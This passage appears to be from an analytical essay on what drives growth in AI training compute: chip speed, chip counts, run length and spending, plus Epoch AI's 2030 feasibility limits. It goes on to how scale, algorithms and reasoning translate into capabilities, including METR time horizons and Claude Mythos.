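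To separate the causes, Epoch AI studied 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Training compute is the number of chips times the speed each one reaches times the training time, so multiplying the yearly growth rates of these three factors gives the growth rate of the total.

| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
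|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 33% |

Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are measured on a logarithmic scale. If one factor doubles and another quadruples, the total rises eightfold, and the second factor accounts for two thirds of the growth. The three rates in the table multiply to about 3.6, slightly less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in total compute, because developers don't publish all three numbers for every model. When the analysis covers the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

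The table has no separate row for number format because Epoch AI rates each chip in the format the developer trained in, so a switch to shorter numbers counts as a faster chip. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles speed, which adds about 12% a year when spread over six years. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the yearly growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold, probably because developers were then moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, so this source of growth will run out.

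Utilisation seems to have contributed little. Epoch AI's estimates, which cover only 22 models, rose about 1.1-fold a year. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, compares utilisation in large training runs over six years and finds less than a twofold difference. Even keeping utilisation steady takes work as clusters grow. In a benchmark that Suleyman cites, using 32 times as many H100s (256 instead of 8) made training a small language model only 16.5 times faster.

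### An example from Suleyman's numbers

Suleyman illustrates progress in hardware with NVIDIA's A100, which reached 312 teraflops in 2020, and the B200, which reaches 2,250. Blackwell chips like the B200 were still NVIDIA's latest when he published his essay in April 2026, so one way to work out the yearly rate is to spread the gain over six years:

$$\left(\frac{2{,}250}{312}\right)^{1/6} \approx 1.39, \qquad \frac{\ln 1.39}{\ln 5} \approx 0.20$$

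Counted over six years, faster chips would account for about a fifth of the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Suleyman dates the B200 to 2024 and counts four years, which gives a chip improvement of 1.64-fold a year and a share of 31%. The six-year count slightly understates the chips' share, because it starts when one generation launched and ends when another was about to be replaced. Using Rubin's 4,000 teraflops for 2026 gives 1.53-fold a year and a share of 26%, almost the same as Epoch AI's 27%.

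Speed per chip also overstates how much cheaper computing has become. Epoch AI estimates that an A100 cost about $15,000 and an H100 about $30,000, so the H100 was about three times as fast but gave only 1.6 times as much computing per dollar. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, while the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold trend, and spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth.

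This weakens forecasts that depend on better hardware. Chips that improve 1.41-fold a year need 20 years to become a thousand times faster. In the three years that Suleyman allowed for his first thousandfold increase, they would become 2.8 times faster. The remaining factor of more than 350 would have to come from elsewhere, so a forecast like his is mostly a prediction about how much companies will spend.

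### Did cheaper computing cause the spending?

Someone who credits hardware can reply that companies spent more because computing had become cheap enough to be worth buying. The early history supports this. According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), neural networks were still too slow for large-scale use in 2009. Moving them to graphics chips made them 5 to 15 times faster at first, and more than 35 times faster by 2012, when AlexNet won its contest. Without a speed-up of that size, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken about seven months, so a speed-up that looks small on a logarithmic scale can decide whether anyone starts a project.

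Better hardware also helped developers use more chips at once. Suleyman notes that the links between machines in a cluster sped up from 200 gigabits per second in 2018 to 800 in 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown includes this benefit in the growth from using more chips.

But the reply is weaker for recent years, because spending kept rising even when computing was not getting cheaper. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) found that Amazon's cloud prices for GPUs had not fallen since at least 2017, and that the A100 offered only 5% more full-precision arithmetic per dollar than the chip before it. Shorter number formats reduced costs more in that period. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat again from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

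Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept signing contracts for more. Companies that buy more as the price rises are probably responding to what their models earn. Cheap computing therefore seems to better explain how the boom could start than why it has continued.

### Three earlier studies of the trend

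OpenAI's 2018 study "AI and Compute" (now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The researchers attributed most of this growth to people finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. They expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon.

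Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2019) that the growth in compute could easily suggest that very capable systems would arrive later, although many people took it as a sign that they would arrive sooner. If progress needs about ten times as much compute each year, and most of the increase comes from bigger budgets, progress will slow when budgets stop growing.

The 3.4-month doubling ended within about two years. Lohn and Musser calculated that the trend line had reached 20,000 petaflop-days by the time GPT-3 came out, but training GPT-3 took about 3,600. (A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) If extended to July 2025, the line would reach about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI was right that training compute would keep growing quickly, but it has since grown four- or fivefold a year rather than tenfold.

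Thompson and colleagues estimated how much compute it takes to make models more accurate. In theory, halving a model's error takes at least four times as much data, and 16 times as much compute if the number of parameters has to grow with the data. From published results, they estimated that halving the error on ImageNet had taken about 500 times as much compute. A second estimate, based on the hardware that researchers reported using, was even higher. It implied that cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 10²⁸ FLOP and $100 billion, which they called prohibitive.

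Nobody has trained an image classifier with 10²⁸ FLOP, so the forecast for ImageNet remains untested. But companies have come close to that much compute for language models. The independent analyst estimates that the largest runs of 2026 use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about an eighth as much. At $3 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, 10²⁸ FLOP would now cost about $21 billion. Thompson and colleagues were right that better results would need far more compute, but they underestimated how much companies would pay for it. Algorithms also improved faster than they expected. They equated three years of better algorithms with ten times the compute, or about 2.2-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI now estimates threefold a year.

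Lohn and Musser calculated when OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling would have to stop. If it continued, the largest training run, at Google's cloud prices, would cost more than the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and more than the entire US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the 2026 date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, a single model would also need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

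Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so. They assumed that about 28 million NVIDIA GPUs went to data centres each year, but NVIDIA reportedly shipped only 3.76 million in 2023. Because the doubling time was so short, this overestimate changes the predicted date by only ten months. They were less accurate in expecting future progress to depend much more on algorithms and specialised uses than on larger training runs. Developers kept enlarging the runs, though more slowly.

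The same argument applies to the current trend. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and if training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a single run in about 2033 will cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. Fivefold growth must therefore also end, probably well before then.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and what six more years of fourfold annual growth would produce. Epoch modelled four limits separately. It gave each uncertain input a range, drew values at random many times, and took the lowest of the four as the actual limit.

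| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | How it looks at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | looser |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | looser overall, but memory is short |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | tighter for text |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | slightly looser |

Training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year so far. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would become 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026, which is between the estimates for Grok 4 and for this year's largest runs. Starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030.

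### Power

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a combined peak demand of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that, and training to last three times as long:

$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

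One estimate was that a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and that one company might get 2 to 45 gigawatts by linking several sites.

Companies are getting there early. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years before, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, as Epoch AI found, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Meta used all of it for one run of 8.6 months, at 40% utilisation, the run would reach

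$$3.7 \times 10^{6} \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 2.26 \times 10^{7} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{28}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or twice that with 8-bit numbers. A network of a few such sites could reach Epoch AI's figure for 2030.

The electricity grid remains a concern. In 2024 new power plants in the US waited five years on average for a grid connection, and new transmission lines took about ten. Epoch AI nevertheless finds that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, so they must be finding ways to avoid these delays. Musk's company, for example, installed its own gas turbines around Memphis. This may not work for several much larger sites at once. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would probably slow soon because larger projects take longer to plan and build, and because investors would want to see returns before paying for the next step.

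### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so global supply would have to reach about 100 million by 2030. The main bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which was nearly sold out until 2026, and the packaging step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

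Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total of a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, three years before Epoch AI's deadline. *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, also forecasts 100 million by the end of that year. If each new chip is 1.44 times as fast as one from the year before, as Epoch AI had assumed, 2.5-fold growth in capacity means about 74% more chips a year, well within Epoch AI's range.

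Shortages have made chips more expensive but have not stopped the growth. Memory still seems to be in short supply. Suleyman wrote in April 2026 that demand from AI had caused a global memory shortage that was raising smartphone prices.

Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run would get 16% to 40% of the world's AI chips, which looks too high. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips for all its work, including serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a later estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which could leave even fewer chips for training. But if the supply reaches several hundred million chips by 2030, the largest training run would need less than a tenth of them.

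### Data

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. To convert text into compute, it used Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the compute formula gives

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2$$

so one reading of the whole web supports a run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might triple the supply. After allowing for poor-quality data and repeated readings, the researchers arrived at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens, the widest range of the four limits.

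Sparse models need more text than this formula implies. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that about 240 tokens per active parameter may be best for a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3. The formula then becomes C = D²/40, and training on the web's text once supports a run of only 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the largest estimate for 2026. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 2,800 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion. Training on the web's text four times would allow a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, with little loss if the results of experiments on repeated text still hold at that scale.

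Developers also have options that Epoch AI left out of its limit. Reinforcement learning uses compute without needing new web text, and models can write their own training text where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI roughly estimated that producing enough good synthetic text for a model would take about as much compute as training it. Data is therefore a tighter limit on pretraining with human text than Epoch AI thought, but not necessarily on training as a whole.

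### Communication delay and the length of a run

A model has to finish one batch before it can start the next, so delays add up over a run. Epoch AI worked through the case of data centres spread around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each update would take at least 0.11 seconds, because signals cannot travel faster than light does in the fibre. In 300 days that allows about 240 million updates, and with 60 million tokens in each batch,

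$$2.4 \times 10^{8} \times 6 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{16}\ \text{tokens}$$

which is enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre could set a lower limit, but still at least 15 times above the 2030 projection.

OpenAI and Google have since trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Fast links now join 72 chips, instead of the 8 that Epoch AI assumed. But training may become inefficient long before delay makes it impossible. Another analysis, summarised by Longterm Wiki, found that on the hardware of the time, runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would waste much of their computing power moving data.

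The length of training runs may be a more immediate limit. They have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that a run should not last much longer than about nine months. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives more time to compute, but with older chips and methods. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, a year's head start costs a factor of about 4.05. The value of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

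$$\frac{T}{4.05^{T}}, \qquad \text{which is highest at } T = \frac{1}{\ln 4.05} \approx 0.71\ \text{years}$$

or 8.6 months. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster. That would be just enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

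### Money

Epoch AI did not model whether companies would pay for such a run, which needs a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It suggested that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Money is now less of a limit than it seemed in 2024. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone reached $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on computing, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

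Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

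If performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to spend about 2.7 times as much each year as the year before to sustain fourfold growth at that stage. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US economic output. You thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI is already speeding up the economy dramatically. The independent analyst's forecast includes a slowdown to about 2.2-fold growth a year after 2028, and reaches Epoch AI's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 2031. Even if spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing for some years because companies would still be adding better chips to the ones they had.

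## What greater size has meant for capability

More chips and more text will probably keep lowering the loss, but a small fall in loss can greatly improve a model's performance on one task and leave its performance on another unchanged. Judging by direct measurements of capability, larger training runs account for much of the progress since 2012. But capability has also risen quickly in years when published network sizes hardly changed.

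### From loss to tasks

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, giving GPT-3 ten times as many parameters would lower its loss by about 0.03. If the improvement spread evenly over all tokens, the model would give each correct token about 3% more probability than before, say 51.5% instead of 50%. Hardly anyone would notice. If all of it came from one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would fall by 3, and their probability would rise by a factor of

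$$e^{3} \approx 20$$

for example from 4.5% to 90%. Those tokens might be the answers to sums, or the one line that makes a program work. Nobody can tell from the scaling law which of these will happen.

Long tasks magnify small gains. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is p¹⁰⁰, so

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

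One extra percentage point of accuracy per step nearly triples the success rate. On a task with only one step, the same gain raises the success rate by one point. But if accuracy per step rises from 50% to 51%, the success rate over 100 steps stays practically zero.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

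$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Halving a model's error rate doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. This helps explain why people can look at the same models and disagree about whether progress is slowing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the error rate cannot fall below zero, so its improvements get smaller, while task length has no upper limit and can keep growing exponentially.

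Real models follow the formula only loosely. Sinha and colleagues gave seven open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, a model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total right for many more turns. Greater size made models more reliable at a task that smaller ones could already do. Even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

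The models also got less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own, and the larger ones were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one turn, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model and no larger, completed over 100.

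*When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) notes that agents working on real jobs sometimes notice an error and fix it, and that sometimes one error causes several more. It also finds that breaking a long job into short parts that can be checked separately favours smaller models. The formula shows why a small gain can matter so much, but it is too simple to predict how well a particular agent will do.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

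In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that language models acquire some abilities abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models did no better than chance and models above a certain scale did far better. Their examples included three-digit subtraction, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. If this were generally true, a much larger network might have abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.

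Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring method, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right:

| Accuracy per digit | Answers with all five digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A model that gets steadily better at individual digits as it grows will seem to go from hopeless to good at multi-digit answers over a fairly short range of sizes. Much of this jump disappears with a smoother score, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

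The jumps also looked sharper because researchers had few models to compare. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump if someone tests five models across an enormous range of compute. With dozens of models, they found smooth S-shaped curves for four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent. They could often predict where scores would rise sharply, using only models that did slightly better than chance.

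But some jumps in ability remain under better scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who found that certain abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, whichever kind of score they used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. How well the models learned facts from the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies. Both changes appeared in the loss itself, which is a smooth measure.

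The scoring method explains many of the jumps but not all. Du's threshold is a level of loss, and a small network trained on enough text can often reach the same loss as a larger one. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, that larger models gradually get better at using examples in a prompt and post-training makes them better at following instructions. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect new abilities at a particular parameter count, such as 100 trillion, the number of synapses in the brain.

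### Predicting test scores from compute

If abilities mostly improve smoothly, a forecaster might be able to predict test scores directly from training compute. Owen tried this in 2024 by fitting curves to the scores of public models from many developers. An S-shaped curve is suitable because a test score cannot go below zero or above 100%. The method's weakness, as Ruan and colleagues note, is that developers differ in how much performance they get from the same compute.

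Ruan's group tried to get around this by studying 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Models that did well on one standard test tended to do well on the others. A single factor explained nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three factors explained about 97%. The main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each family, but its level at a given amount of compute differed between families.

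The researchers fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The underlying factors predicted scores far better than training compute did. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, which held up well four months later against 20 new releases, including Llama 3.1 405B. The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

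This is good evidence that capability improves in an orderly way, but it helps less with the kind of forecast chip makers make. The method uses a model's scores on other tests, so somebody has to train the model first. Someone who knows only the next network's size has to rely on size, which is the weaker predictor.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what the best developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested some 2,400 more. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to the score that 98% of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train Kimi K2, that score is 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science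 questions.

To test whether the curves last, they fitted each one to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, up to March 2025. Each curve was meant to have 98% of models below it. The share of new models below it missed that target by 2.2 percentage points on average, modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. These figures measure how many models scored above the curve, not how far off the predicted scores were. Four of the six curves stayed stable, but the curve for mathematics kept shifting upward, so a forecast from compute alone would soon have been too low.

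Size matters much more for some tests than others. Between the earliest and latest models in the study, the best attainable score for a network with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger networks kept a clear lead. This makes sense if storing facts requires many weights but a small network can learn to reason. The mathematics gains came mainly at high levels of training compute, so the small networks that became good at it had probably trained on a great deal of text.

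### Compute, algorithms and longer reasoning

Researchers estimate how much of the progress came from scale by comparing the compute that older and newer methods need to reach the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months, but they still attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement over the period to more compute and 5% to 40% to better algorithms.

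More recent growth rates point the same way. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms are worth another threefold, compute accounts for

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} \approx 59\%$$

of the combined growth. Since faster chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in compute, they contribute roughly a sixth of the total.

That calculation treats compute and algorithms as separate, but they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones to see how much each had helped. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Ho's group had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, so these changes seemed to explain only a small part of it.

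Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the main kind of language network before it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the scale of 2023 gave this breakdown:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
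|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains in the first two rows, which make up 88% of the total, depend on scale. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute, all the algorithmic progress of the period might have been worth a factor of 20, less than a decade of hardware improvement.

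The table depends on a long extrapolation. The transformers in the experiments had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and a small error in either curve's slope would greatly change the figure of 352. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap between them. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in training data, which could account for part of the remaining difference from 22,000.

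If they are right, hardware deserves more than a sixth of the credit, because many of the best ideas would have helped little without larger training runs. The next good idea would also be harder to find, since one that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment. And if growth in compute slows, algorithmic progress will probably slow with it, so forecasts that extend the two trends separately may overestimate progress.

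Neither study covers the years since 2023, when new kinds of post-training and longer reasoning greatly improved capability. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would take about a year and five months if compute grew fivefold a year. A model that reasons for longer also costs more per answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked whether models could handle longer tasks simply because people were spending more on each attempt. Under strict cost limits, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months. This is only a partial answer, because the models may have been succeeding mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

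### Faster progress at similar sizes

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of task length. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

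METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time in November at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had reported the same pace and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending, but there was no sign of one by November.

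Training compute alone is unlikely to explain a trend this steep. Even if a model's errors per step halved every time its training compute doubled, task length would grow only as fast as compute, fivefold a year, which is half the observed rate. Loss has never fallen nearly that fast in a scaling experiment. Part of the difference presumably comes from better algorithms and from post-training, which teaches models to check their work and recover from mistakes.

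Epoch AI's capabilities index combines 37 benchmarks into one score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The index has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures since 2023. The data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, which started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

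Capability has also become much cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but estimates vary widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier. If a model that fits on a single card can match the previous year's best model, the earlier model's capability cannot have come from its size.

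All this is awkward for anyone who forecasts capability from parameter counts. Imagine someone in March 2023 who knew that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, and also knew that the largest open model of mid-2026 would have 2.8 trillion. By the 2020 scaling law, that increase multiplies the loss by

$$0.95^{\log_2 (2.8/1.8)} \approx 0.97$$

The forecaster would have known the exact sizes and expected very little to change. Jensen Huang, by contrast, was wrong about size by a factor of at least 56, but anyone who took his 100 trillion parameters to mean much more capable AI was right about capability. Training compute is a safer guide than parameters because it kept growing throughout, but it leaves out much of what happened after pretraining.

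The measurements may overstate what the models can do, since most use tasks that a computer can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR tried tasks that need judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

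OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate in the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's figures gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or a doubling every five months. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points at each date, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, the October horizon is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same kind of data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work and that the gap is widening. The OpenAI figures clearly support the first claim. They support the second only if the horizon is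 really doubling more slowly than METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months, and the estimate is too rough to be sure.

### Claude Mythos and the return of larger models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, that 8-point gain would take about seven months.

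A much larger pretraining run is an obvious explanation. According to leaks, Mythos belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. The blog's author guesses from Anthropic's total chip supply that training took about 10²⁷ FLOP, and notes that this is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute predicts for a leading model in 2026. If so, Mythos may have been a big step for Anthropic without being unusually large for its date. The outside estimate that Mythos has 5 to 10 trillion parameters assumes a run of that size, so it doesn't confirm the guess.

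Todd warned that the jump was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not sustain. If so, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He says that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because progress kept accelerating.

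The data on unreleased models come from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that number very uncertain.

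This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a return to giant networks caused the recent acceleration. But it concerns only the change in pace, and the earlier pace already depended on compute growing several-fold every year. If Anthropic had stopped enlarging its training runs in 2025, progress might have been much slower, no matter how much AI helped its researchers.

Outsiders also can't verify much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it mainly covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

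Without published sizes, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of Mythos's advantage came from having more parameters. A larger dense network, a much sparser one with the same number of active parameters, or a network of ordinary size with longer reinforcement learning could each produce a similar improvement. High prices or slow answers would not prove that the model is larger, because they also depend on profit margins and on how long the model reasons.

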